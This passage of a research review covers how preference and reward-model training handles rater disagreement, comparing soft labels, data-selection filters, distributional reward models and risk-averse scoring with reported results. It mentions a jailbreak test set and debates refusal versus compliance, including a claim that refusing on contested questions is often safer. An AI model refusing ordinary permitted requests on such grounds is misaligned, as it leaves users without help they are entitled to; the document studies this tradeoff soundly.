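| Three of three | 0.10 | 0.40 |

With soft labels, the models mostly couldn't tell contested comments from the others, so their predictions became more cautious for all comments. Their AUROC for finding contested comments was between 0.60 and 0.66, similar to that of the detectors for preference data. A model that could tell them apart would lower only its predictions for the contested comments.

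How much this drawback matters depends on whose opinions the model is meant to predict. If 85% of a large population would call a comment sexist, three people drawn at random from it would all agree 62% of the time. When they did, this measure would count a prediction of 85% as an error, even though it is exactly right for the population. In this dataset, however, the same three people judged every comment in a given dialect, so the more cautious predictions are worse as descriptions of those three people's opinions.

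A reward model trained on vote shares could behave in the same way. If it can't identify which pairs divide people, it will also narrow the reward gap on pairs that everyone agrees about. The ranking would stay the same, but reinforcement learning would steer the policy less firmly away from responses that all raters reject. A developer could compensate by lowering the drift penalty, but this would widen the effective gaps on contested items again.

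### No gain in accuracy on hate speech

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) used HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 posts that three people each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Half of the 1,892 test posts were contested, and the researchers kept all of them. They trained one model on majority labels, one on soft labels and one with a separate output for each annotator, and found no significant benefit even on contested posts.

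| Training | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, contested posts | Average confidence when wrong on hateful-or-offensive splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Separate outputs | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change to the training can repair unreliable labels, and that dataset builders should redesign the questions, for instance with a graded scale of harm. But their accuracy measure counts only the majority label as correct. On a post that raters split 2–1, a model that gives the minority label a third of the probability scores no better than one that ignores it. Accuracy therefore measures whether soft labels help a model predict the majority label, which isn't their main purpose. Soft labels should also lower a model's confidence on its mistakes, and they did, though separate outputs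 lowered it more.

Across these experiments, training on vote shares changes a model's confidence more reliably than it changes which answer the model ranks first. In a reward model, confidence is the size of the gap between two answers' scores. That gap matters for reinforcement learning but not for best-of-N selection, and benchmarks that report only accuracy don't measure the benefit.

### Comparing removal, weights and vote shares on preference data

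Each of the experiments with reward models covers part of the question. Gooding and Mansoor selected items by agreement but didn't use vote shares. Zhang and colleagues compared training on majority labels with training on every vote and found similar accuracy. Fang and colleagues compared majority labels with vote shares after dropping evenly split items. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the loss to the level of agreement, but used votes simulated by a language model.

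MultiPref and HelpSteer2 include individual votes, so a developer could run a fuller comparison by training the same reward model on all the items with vote shares, on all the items with majority labels weighted by the margin, and on the unanimous items alone. A fourth run should drop as many items at random as the unanimity filter removes, because otherwise a poor result for the filter could come from having less data, as with Jamison and Gurevych's strict filter, rather than from losing the contested items in particular.

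The test items should keep all their votes, and the developer should report results for contested and unanimous items separately, along with how well the predicted vote shares match the real ones. The test set also needs to be large. If two models rank 15% of pairs differently, the 95% margin on the difference in their accuracy is about 3.4 percentage points with 500 test items, the number Zhang and colleagues held out from each dataset. Reducing the margin to 1.5 points takes about 2,600 items, roughly a quarter of MultiPref.

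## What happened when a model, not a vote count, picked the items to drop?

Developers who don't have several votes per item can use a trained model to guess which items will harm training, then drop or down-weight those items. Papers on these methods call the items "difficult", "noisy" or "divergent", and few examine whether people would disagree about them.

### What a model's loss, gap and spread measure

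Developers mainly use three signals: the loss on an item's recorded label, the reward gap, and the spread among several models. The gap is the recorded winner's reward minus the recorded loser's, so it is negative when the model gives the recorded loser a higher reward. Because the loss falls as the gap rises, the items with the highest loss also have the lowest gaps.

The spread among models mostly reflects epistemic uncertainty, not disagreement among raters. Loss and signed gap don't measure disagreement either. The table shows a model that has learned the population's preferences perfectly, on items with one vote each.

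| People who prefer A | Recorded vote | How often | Signed gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | A | 95% | 2.94 | 0.05 |
| 95% | B | 5% | −2.94 | 3.00 |
| 75% | A | 75% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| 75% | B | 25% | −1.10 | 1.39 |
| 50% | either | 100% | 0 | 0.69 |

The loss is highest when a rater votes against the majority on an item that nearly everyone agrees on. Evenly split items rank in the middle, and an item with 75% support can have a high or low loss depending on which raters voted.

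Dropping every item with a loss above 1 would remove the dissenting votes on the 75–25 items and keep the majority's. The remaining votes would look unanimous, so no finite gap would fit them. With single votes, a loss filter can therefore exaggerate preferences more than keeping only the items on which four raters agree. Ranking items by the absolute size of the gap, smallest first, would find the evenly split items first.

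### Dropping the items with the highest loss

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that some preference items are too difficult for a given model and that training on them makes it worse. Their method, Selective DPO, splits the data randomly in half, trains a DPO model on each half and measures its loss on the other half. After three such splits, every item has three losses from models that never trained on it. The method averages these, drops the items with the highest averages, and trains the final policy on the rest, from easiest to hardest.

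The main test used only the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs labeled by automated scoring. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges a policy's answers to 805 prompts against GPT-4-Turbo's. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Starting model | Training items | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
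|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | All | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Easiest half | 28.9% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | All | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Easiest half | 25.3% | 24.9% |

Gao and colleagues report win-rate gains of 9–16%. These are percentage points, so the win rate on Mistral more than doubles. Controlling for length reduces the gains to 12.0 and 6.7 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to favour longer responses. They chose to keep half of the data after seeing results on the same 805 prompts, though with ArmoRM as the judge. This choice may have inflated the results somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain gains of this size.

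The dropped items contained useful signal. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the Mistral policy scored 30.4% after training on all the items and 14.5% after training on the easiest half. Gao and colleagues say this happened because many difficult items involve mathematics and because the policy often gave correct answers in a conversational form that the test doesn't accept. Keeping 60% of the items instead of half brought the score back to 28.6%. On Llama 3, the score fell from 54.8% to 48.8%.

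### Were the difficult items mislabelled, or would people split on them?

Gao and colleagues tested whether the difficult items had wrong labels by flipping the labels of the hardest 40% in a smaller, curated dataset of about 7,000 pairs. Performance still dropped when training reached those items, so they concluded that label noise is not the primary cause.

Flipping labels is a crude test because it helps only if more than half of the flipped labels were wrong. If 30% of the hardest 40% are mislabelled, flipping them all raises the errors from 12% of the dataset to 28%. The paper's examples suggest such a mixture of right and wrong labels. In one of the three hardest items, the prompt is a request to add punctuation to a short phrase. The response labelled as better goes on to describe the coast of North America, while the other just punctuates the phrase. Gao and colleagues consider the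 hardest items likely to be mislabelled, while those near the 60% mark have correct labels but need skills such as adding large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino.

The result also fits items on which people would split evenly. Suppose 60 of 100 items have 95% agreement, the other 40 divide people evenly, and each item gets one vote. A perfectly calibrated model's loss is highest on the three erroneous votes among the clear items, and next highest on the evenly split items. The hardest 40 items therefore contain three errors and 37 random votes. Flipping all 40 labels corrects the errors but leaves the other 37 as random as before. Dropping all 40 removes the errors and those 37 random votes, which also lets the gaps between other responses grow.

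Three other findings help to separate difficulty from disagreement:

- **The order in which models learn items was stable.** Gao and colleagues followed 300 test items through ten training runs on each of four models. They recorded when each model began to reliably favour the labelled winner, and found a similar order across runs. But an item labelled with a minority's vote would also come late in every run, because its label never changes.
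- **GPT-4's ratings differed little between difficulty levels.** If the hardest items were mostly near-ties, the two responses should have had closer ratings than on easy items. Instead, the distributions overlapped substantially. This counts against near-ties, at least as GPT-4 sees them, but one judge's ratings can't show whether people's tastes conflict.
- **Larger models benefited from more of the difficult items.** The best share of the curated dataset to keep was 64% for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for one with 7 billion and 81% for one with 14 billion.

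The effect of model size is the best evidence for the difficulty explanation. No model can predict a random vote, so a larger one shouldn't benefit from training on it. The figures come from the peaks of curves fitted to ten runs per model, and larger models might also tolerate random labels better. Still, a larger model probably learns something from some of the items that a small model should drop. Even if difficulty explains those items, that doesn't show how many of the rest people would disagree on. To find out, a developer would have to collect several human votes on a sample of items from each difficulty level.

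### Keeping the items with the smallest gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They calculate each item's implicit reward gap using a published preference-trained model and the version from before that training. They then keep the 10% of items with the smallest gaps and train a different model on them.

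They argue that small gaps give stronger training signals. As with any single-winner label, the gradient shrinks as the gap grows, so an item that the model already ranks correctly and confidently has little effect on training.

However, the argument assumes that gaps are zero or positive, but the method ranks them by signed value, so the most negative come first. If the scoring model disagrees with the labels on 30% of items, it prefers the rejected response in every item kept. The pull is even larger at negative gaps (0.95 at −3, compared with 0.5 at zero), but if the label is wrong, it moves the model in the wrong direction. Qi and colleagues themselves call negative gaps undesirable.

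They trained reward models on four datasets, of which only SHP has human preferences. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Dataset | Smallest gaps (10%) | Random 10% | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

For all four datasets, training on the selected tenth of items worked better than training on a random tenth, but training on the full data worked best for three of them. On the reasoning part of the benchmark, the selected items did worse than the full data for all four, and the score for Skywork fell from 83.5% to 61.4%. The method reduces the compute needed for training, but these results don't show that the other 90% of items are harmful.

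The items with the smallest gaps also don't seem to be the best ones. On SHP, keeping 5% instead of 10% reduced accuracy from 70.6% to 62.8%. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the drop, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and about 6,100 pairs from UltraFeedback, a tenth of that dataset, were enough to reach 73.3%. A simpler explanation is that many of the most negative gaps come from bad labels, though the datasets differ in other ways too.

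### Why do the two methods recommend opposite selections?

The two methods rank items on essentially the same scale. An item with low held-out loss has a large positive gap, so Gao and colleagues keep items from the end of the scale that Qi and colleagues discard. Both report higher AlpacaEval 2 win rates from training on their selected items than from training on all of UltraFeedback.

| | Selective DPO | Smallest implicit gaps |
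|---|---|---|
| Scoring models | Trained on the other half of the same dataset | A separate model with earlier preference training |
| Items kept | Easiest 50% | Hardest 10% |
| Policies | Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | Tülu 3 8B |
| Win rate, all items | 12.5% and 15.5% | 16.8% |
| Win rate, items kept | 28.9% and 25.3% | 19.5% |
| Change in length-controlled win rate | +12.0 and +6.7 points | −0.03 points |

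One likely reason for the conflict is that the scoring models learned their preferences from different sources. Gao and colleagues use models that have already learned from half of the dataset, including any consistent preferences of its automated judge. A high loss therefore marks a label that doesn't fit the rest of the data, because it is wrong, requires an unusual skill or is close to random. Qi and colleagues use a scoring model whose preferences come from outside the dataset. A negative gap may only mean that those preferences differ from the ones behind the labels, and the labels may still be consistent and easy to learn. An item at the same position on the scale can therefore be unpredictable in the first method but offer something new to learn in the second. Neither paper tests this explanation.

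The full data is also a weak baseline. In Qi and colleagues' DPO experiments, a random tenth of the data gave a higher win rate than the full data on three of the four datasets, including UltraFeedback (17.5% against 16.8%). Part of the selected items' advantage over the full data may therefore come from training on fewer items.

Qi and colleagues included Selective DPO as a baseline, and it reached only 15.7% on UltraFeedback. But they kept 10% of the items for every method, and Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too few leaves only the simplest examples and hurts performance. Qi and colleagues also describe the baseline in terms of large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which doesn't match the original method's use of held-out loss.

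On UltraFeedback, the dataset both papers use, the evidence for dropping the hardest items is stronger because most of the gain remains after controlling for length. The gain from selecting the smallest gaps disappears, although on Skywork the length-controlled rate still rose from 18.1% to 20.6%. A fair comparison would train the same policy on the easiest half, the hardest tenth and random subsets of both sizes. Both papers use an AI system to judge policies, so neither shows which selection would better serve people who disagree.

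### Two reward models that choose items for each other

A model that filters its own training data can reinforce its mistakes, because it drops the labels that contradict them. To avoid this, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, train two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model picks the items with the lowest loss under its own predictions, and the other model trains on those. The method also sorts the data from large reward gaps to small ones before each pass, but it doesn't measure how much the two models disagree.

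The main goal was higher benchmark accuracy. For reward models trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, accuracy on RewardBench was 66.5% with ordinary training and 77.6% when a model picked the items to drop. When the researchers flipped 40% of the training labels at random, accuracy was 64.4% with ordinary training and 74.4% with the model's selection.

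Most of this gain was achieved without dropping any items. A single reward model that used the same ordering and kept everything reached 73.7% on the original labels, which accounts for 7.2 of the 11.1 points. A single model that filtered by its own loss reached only 71.2%. Random flips are also a favourable test for a loss filter, since they usually contradict a pattern the model can learn from other items, whereas a real minority preference may follow a pattern of its own.

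Another experiment is more relevant to rater disagreement. The researchers identified "ambiguous" items, on which a model's loss fluctuated during training and its predictions were close to random. They inspected these manually and found that they included pairs people also find hard to tell apart. They then trained separate reward models on the ambiguous items, the low-loss items and the full data, and used each to train a policy. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with reference answers. On helpfulness prompts, the policy from the ambiguous items lost 47% of comparisons, against 25% for the full data and 22% for the low-loss items.

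This result supports leaving such pairs out when the only alternative is to train on a single winner. Like Gooding and Mansoor's result for their lowest-agreement set, it doesn't show how well training on the same pairs would work with vote shares as labels.

### Conflicts between criteria

Labels can also conflict because they reflect different qualities, such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, assume that each item has a label for only one quality. They train a small reward model for each quality and use the models for the other qualities to check the label. The score they calculate is

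preference divergence = −(sum of the other models' gaps in favour of the labelled winner).

Each gap is scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and an item's score is the negated sum of its gaps. The method keeps the items with the most negative scores, where the other models strongly support the label. With three other qualities, gaps of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 give a score of −2.4. A near-tie with gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and 0 scores −0.2, and a conflict with gaps of 0.9, −0.8 and −0.3 scores 0.2. The method is likely to drop both the near-tie and the conflict, so it selects for clear winners as well as for agreement between criteria.

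The target was again an AI judge's verdict. On UltraFeedback with a Llama 3.1 policy, keeping the 30% of items that the model selected gave an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 21.0%, compared with 15.2% for all items and 14.7% for a random 30%. The length-controlled win rate was 26.1% with the selected items and 21.1% with all items. Keeping items from the opposite end of the model's scale produced a policy worse than the starting model.

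Checking for conflicts accounts for only a small part of this gain. A simpler filter, which uses one reward model for all qualities and keeps the labels that match its predictions, reached 19.6%. The paper treats conflicts mainly as a data-quality problem, assuming that each item has a true overall winner. If one person values brevity and another values detail, there may be no such winner, and the conflict filter would remove the items that show this.

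### Votes that depart from a general reward model

Sometimes the votes that contradict a general model are exactly what a developer wants to learn. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, train separate reward models for seven countries on votes from PRISM. The target is therefore one group's preferences. Their filter keeps only the votes that contradict a general reward model, because the others teach nothing specific to the country. They then reduce the weight of votes that contradict it strongly:

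weight = min(e^(g/T), 1),

where g is the general model's reward for the voter's choice minus its reward for the alternative, and T is a setting that controls how fast the weight falls. With T = 1, a vote has full weight if the general model agrees with it, a weight of 0.33 if g is −1.10 and a weight of 0.05 if g is −3.

The table shows average accuracy across the seven countries, first on all test pairs and then on the distinctive pairs (those the filter would keep).

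| Training | All pairs | Distinctive pairs |
|---|---|---|
| General model, no further training | 58.6% | – |
| All of the country's votes, full weight | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Weighting alone reduced overall accuracy by one point and accuracy on the distinctive pairs by a third. We would expect this if the votes that contradict the general model contain information about the country, because the weights pull the reward back toward the general model. Filtering alone overcorrected, because a model that trains only on disagreements with the general model learns to contradict it even where the country's voters agree with it.

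The combination improves on plain training by only 0.6 points, or 1.3 after tuning, though it uses between a third and a half of the data. Oh and colleagues say higher accuracy on the distinctive pairs isn't always better, because a very high score may indicate a biased model. They also accept that a strong departure from the general model may be an error.

### Weights learned from a target set

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learn a weight for each training item instead of defining bad items in advance. They start with equal weights and a small set of trusted target items. After a stretch of training, they calculate how a slight change in each training item's weight would have changed the model's loss on the target items. They raise a weight if raising it would have lowered the loss, reduce it otherwise, and repeat. A simple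 function can also predict an item's weight from its features, so developers can assign weights to new data.

In one experiment, the training data was about 155,000 votes by users of Arena, a site for comparing AI models. The target was a benchmark-like set of preferences about science, mathematics and coding, with labels from qualified people or automatic checks. On held-out items of the same kind as the target, the loss was 0.578 with learned weights and 0.619 with the best method that only selected items. Learned weights cut the loss by 15% compared with equal weights, which implies a loss of about 0.68 for equal weights. A model that gave every response the same reward would have a loss of 0.69, so training on the votes with equal weights barely improved predictions of the target labels.

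The down-weighted votes weren't necessarily wrong. A vote about the tone of a letter may be sincere and repeatable without improving accuracy on mathematics. Driss and colleagues also report that a mixture of human votes and labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash was more useful with learned weights than with equal weights, and more useful than the human votes alone.

The target can be any differentiable measure of the model's performance. A developer who cares about disagreement could collect several votes on a few thousand items and use the error in predicted vote shares as the target. The procedure would then raise the weight of single votes that help the model predict how raters split, including votes that a loss filter would drop.

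## Can disagreement be handled when the reward is used rather than when it is learned?

A developer who weights or drops items decides before training how much a dissenting vote counts. The developer can instead train a distributional reward model on every vote at full weight and deal with disagreement later, when using the rewards to train a policy or select among its responses. The reward model then keeps the information about disagreement, so the developer can treat disagreement differently in each application. For example, the same reward model could serve a medical chatbot that avoids divisive answers and a poetry assistant that ignores the spread in predicted rewards.

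### Subtracting the spread from the mean

The simplest way to use the spread is to score each response by a lower confidence bound,

score = μ − λσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted reward, and λ sets the penalty for spread. Suppose that on a five-point scale the long necklace answer has a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while the short one has a mean of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

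| λ | Score of the long answer | Score of the short answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 3.3 | Long |
| 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.1 | Short |
| 2.33 | 0.1 | 2.1 | Short |

The order reverses at λ = 0.3, the difference between the means divided by the difference between the standard deviations. With λ = 2.33, the score is the 1st percentile of a normal distribution.

The reason for the penalty depends on what σ measures. The penalty protects people who would dislike the response if σ measures disagreement, and guards against mistakenly high scores if σ measures epistemic uncertainty. The formula is the same in both cases, so a gain from using it doesn't show which one the developer has penalised.

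The bound also needs a separate standard deviation for each response, and votes on pairs may not determine these. In the earlier example with means of 1.0 for A and 0.2 for B, standard deviations of 1 and 1 fit the votes as well as 1.4 and 0.2. With λ = 1, the first pair gives A a score of 0 and B a score of −0.8, while the second gives A −0.4 and B 0. Two models that fit the votes equally well can therefore rank the responses in opposite orders.

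### Risk-averse scoring and jailbreaks

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this kind of scoring in 2023 on the HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged some items for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Pooling the two parts hides which criterion a rater used, but at first the reward models could predict it from the prompt, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 applied the same criterion as the human rater, its labels matched the rater's 63% of the time.

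The test set had 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the harmful response gets the higher score. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary helpfulness items on which the model's choice matches the rater's.

| Reward model and score | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
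|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single number | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single number | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean–variance, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean–variance, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring by the 1st percentile instead of the mean cut the jailbreak rate by a third for the mean–variance model and by more than half for the categorical one. Both distributional models had done worse than the ordinary one when scored by their means, so some of the improvement only closed that gap. With 1st-percentile scoring, the mean–variance model got nine more pairs right than the ordinary model trained on both kinds of label, a difference that could be chance. The categorical model got 22 more right, which is probably a real improvement.

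One prompt asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean–variance model gave the article a higher mean than the refusal, but also a higher variance, so the refusal had the higher 1st percentile. The method does not guarantee this result. Refusals also rate differently on helpfulness and harmlessness, because they are harmless but unhelpful, so the model must have learned from other comparisons that the article has the higher variance.

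Mixing the criteria did affect the models' spread. The mean–variance model's r², the share of variation that the responses explain, was 0.89 after training on helpfulness and 0.77 after training on harmlessness, but 0.53 after training on both. If developers have recorded the criterion, however, they can train a separate reward model for each one and combine the scores explicitly. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose risk-averse scoring for cases where nobody recorded the criterion. They scored existing responses and did not train a policy.

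### A policy trained to avoid low rewards

Dorka did train one, in 2024, using the quantile model's percentiles. The reward for the policy was the average over the percentiles of

utility = −e^(−λr),

where r is the reward at a percentile. This curve is steep at low rewards and nearly flat at high ones, so a bad outcome costs more than an equally good one gains. With λ = 2 and rewards between 0 and 1, a response that half the raters score 0 and half score 1 is worth only as much as a response that everyone scores 0.28. For a normal distribution, the utility ranks responses by μ − λσ²/2, which is close to the lower confidence bound.

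Dorka trained two policies from the same fine-tuned Llama 3 model on prompts from HH-RLHF, one to maximise the mean reward and the other to maximise the risk-aware utility. Their mean rewards were similar, but the risk-aware policy had higher rewards at the 5th to 25th percentiles. Dorka takes this as a sign that it writes fewer responses that people would find very poor.

The measurement doesn't support a claim that strong, because the same reward model trained and scored the policies. A policy that learns to raise the model's low percentiles should raise them even if readers would notice no difference. The percentiles also came largely from attribute scores assigned by AI systems, so a low 5th percentile doesn't necessarily mean that some people dislike the response. Dorka leaves training on raters' raw, conflicting votes to future work. Having several people rate each response, and counting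 how often any of them gave a very low rating, would test the claim directly.

### Small gains from a lower bound

Wang and colleagues applied a lower confidence bound (λ = 0.4) to the samples from their diffusion model in best-of-N selection. They compared this with selection by the mean on RMB and on the correctness part of PPE, which has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers.

| Benchmark | Candidates | Accuracy with the mean | Accuracy with the lower bound | Gain |
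|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 2 | 51.21 | 51.27 | 0.06 |
| PPE Correctness | 32 | 57.64 | 57.80 | 0.16 |
| RMB harmlessness | 3 | 62.49 | 62.79 | 0.30 |
| RMB helpfulness | 3 | 68.23 | 68.61 | 0.38 |

The bound did better in all nine settings tested, by 0.06 to 0.38 points. A gain of 0.16 points on PPE is about four more correct choices among 2,555. When Wang and colleagues repeated their main evaluation with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.10 points on PPE Correctness and 0.07 on RMB. That evaluation used a different format, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the smallest gains are within sampling noise. The nine settings also reuse the same prompts with more or fewer candidates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across nine separate tests would be.

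Even a large gain on PPE Correctness would be weak evidence about disagreement. The benchmark's answers to mathematics and coding problems are right or wrong, so a wide spread there is a sign of the model's uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. RMB is somewhat more relevant because it tests helpfulness and harmlessness, but the gains there are too small to matter to most developers. Wang and colleagues trained their policy on the mean reward, so the bound's effect on training is unknown.

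### Declining to decide

The same samples gave much larger gains when the model could abstain. For a pair of responses, Wang and colleagues estimate p, the probability that a random sample of one reward exceeds a random sample of the other. Their uncertainty score is

U = 1 − |2p − 1|,

which is 1 when p is one half and 0.2 when p is 0.9. In best-of-N selection, they use the probability that the runner-up's sampled reward exceeds the winner's. They then set aside the 30% of decisions with the most uncertainty. In the table, the last column is calculated from the other two.

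| RMB test | Accuracy on all decisions | On the 70% retained | On the 30% declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, pairs | 80.8% | 88.1% | 64% |
| Harmlessness, pairs | 74.0% | 78.5% | 63% |
| Helpfulness, best-of-N | 65.7% | 72.2% | 51% |
| Harmlessness, best-of-N | 61.2% | 68.2% | 45% |

The gains on RMB range from 4.6 to 7.3 points. On PPE Correctness, the gains average 2.8 points and range from 1.0 on coding to 6.2 on mathematics.

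These figures aren't comparable with the gains from the lower bound, because the bound changes which response wins, while abstention keeps every ranking but stops counting the doubtful ones. Out of 100 helpfulness pairs, the model originally gets about 81 right. With abstention, it leaves 30 undecided and gets 62 of the other 70 right. If a coin toss settles the 30, the total falls to 77. If a person settles them and is right three times in four, it rises to 84.

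Abstention is therefore useful to a developer with a good fallback, such as collecting more votes, but it may not require a distribution. A developer using a Bradley–Terry model can decline the pairs with the smallest reward gaps, which should also raise accuracy on the rest. Wang and colleagues don't report that baseline. Their results also don't show that people disagree about the declined pairs, since each RMB decision has one correct answer.

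### Removing divisive prompts from a benchmark

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could use a distributional model to find contested items, then remove them or handle them specially. They tried removal on WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to prompts from real users. They ran their five-way classifier on the answers of the five highest-rated models and averaged its divisiveness scores for each prompt.

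They then read the 50 most divisive prompts, about 5% of the benchmark. In 21 of them (42%), some models complied with the request and others refused. Another 8 (16%) were underspecified. The benchmark's judge favoured compliance over refusal in all 21 cases. In six of the underspecified cases, a model asked the user for clarification, and that model lost in five of them.

The case for removing such prompts is that the judge penalises policies many people would accept, such as refusing whenever some users would consider an answer unsafe. But the researchers labelled only the top 50 prompts, so the 42% can't be compared with a rate for ordinary prompts. The labels also record the researchers' own reading rather than a split among several raters. Removing the prompts would also stop the benchmark from measuring how models behave when people disagree about refusals. Counting either response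 as acceptable would keep the prompts without favouring one policy.

This experiment tests removing contested prompts from a benchmark, which gives a biased judge fewer chances to affect the ranking of models. Zhang and colleagues don't test whether removing contested items from training data would improve a reward model. Doing so would discard votes from which the model can learn that people disagree.

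### Who loses when spread counts against a response?

A penalty on spread favours responses that nobody dislikes over responses that some people value highly. The college admissions chatbot of Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how much some users can lose as a result. The paragraph about the Pell Grant, which benefits only the low-income fifth of users, adds 1.2 points of usefulness on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4. If all users value the answer equally without the paragraph, a penalty of λ times the standard deviation makes the chatbot leave the paragraph out whenever λ is above 0.27.

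The standard deviation treats large benefits and large harms the same way. The third row of the table shows an invented response with the same mean and standard deviation as the one in the second row, but most users like it and a fifth find it very harmful. The last column shows the average of Dorka's utility, −e^(−λr), over users, with λ = 0.15.

| Response | Effect on 80% of users | Effect on 20% of users | Mean | Lower bound, λ = 0.4 | Exponential utility |
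|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No paragraph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Pell Grant paragraph | −1 | +10 | 1.2 | −0.56 | −0.97 |
| Harmful to a minority | +3.4 | −7.6 | 1.2 | −0.56 | −1.11 |

The lower bound rejects the second and third responses equally. The exponential utility accepts the paragraph and rejects the harmful response, because it gives most weight to severe losses. With a larger λ of 0.2, it would narrowly reject the paragraph too. Distinguishing the two responses also requires a model that captures the shape of the distribution, because a mean–variance model gives both the same mean and variance, and no scoring rule can then separate them.

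Risk-averse scoring worked on the jailbreaks because the low end of the distribution came from harmlessness labels, and most people would agree that a seriously harmful answer should score low even if it is helpful. That reasoning doesn't apply to disagreements over length or format, where the lowest rating may reflect mild annoyance. In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, such matters of style caused disagreement more often than safety did. A developer could reasonably apply the penalty only to prompts where a bad answer can cause harm, and use the mean elsewhere.

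### Asking the user, or giving more than one answer

Choosing by any of the scores considered so far gives everybody the same response. For the Pell Grant, the chatbot could instead ask about family income and add the paragraph only for low-income users. The average benefit would then be 2 points, compared with 1.2 for always including the paragraph, so asking is worthwhile if the time and annoyance reduce the average user's benefit by less than 0.8 points. The chatbot could ask when the predicted variance is high, but at the present accuracy of detection it would also ask many needless questions.

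An answer that covers several interpretations spares the user a question but takes longer to read. Zhang and colleagues compared such answers with clarifying questions on underspecified prompts from CocoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply fulfil. A language-model judge gave the answers an average of 8.48 out of 10 and the clarifying questions 6.94. A developer who relies on such judges may therefore abandon clarifying questions even where users would welcome them.

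Halpern and colleagues, who would train a separate policy on each of their reward functions, describe three ways to use the policies. The system can query all of them and show the user several answers, or combine these into one consensus statement. It can choose the policy that best matches a preference the user has declared. Or it can pick a policy at random, in proportion to its weight. Take the necklace question, with a weight of 0.75 on a policy that writes long answers and 0.25 on one that writes short ones:

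| Method | Users who get the kind of answer they prefer |
|---|---|
| Always the long answer | 75% |
| Random choice by weight | 62.5% |
| Choice by declared preference | 100%, if the declaration is accurate |
| Both answers | 100%, but everyone gets two answers |

Random choice satisfies fewer people than always serving the majority, because it often gives short answers to people who want long ones. But it sometimes gives the minority what it wants. Halpern and colleagues recommend the method mainly for creative work, where variety across many requests is valuable in itself. For a factual question or personal advice, using declared preferences or giving several answers makes more sense.

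All three methods require the developer to store several policies, and showing several answers requires running them all for each request. This is one reason Halpern and colleagues keep the set of policies small. Another is that giving each person their own policy could reinforce their biases and create echo chambers.

They haven't tested the three methods on users or fine-tuned the separate policies. Instead, they generated 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and ranked them with each reward function. The rankings differed, and often put different responses first, so policies trained on these functions would probably differ too. The rankings were most similar on the Reddit summaries, the dataset on which raters agreed most.

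Halpern and colleagues also accept that matching the population's opinions is sometimes the wrong aim. They think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than taking a side on highly contested or sensitive questions. But too many refusals make a system less useful, and an answer that looks neutral can still favour one side through its framing.
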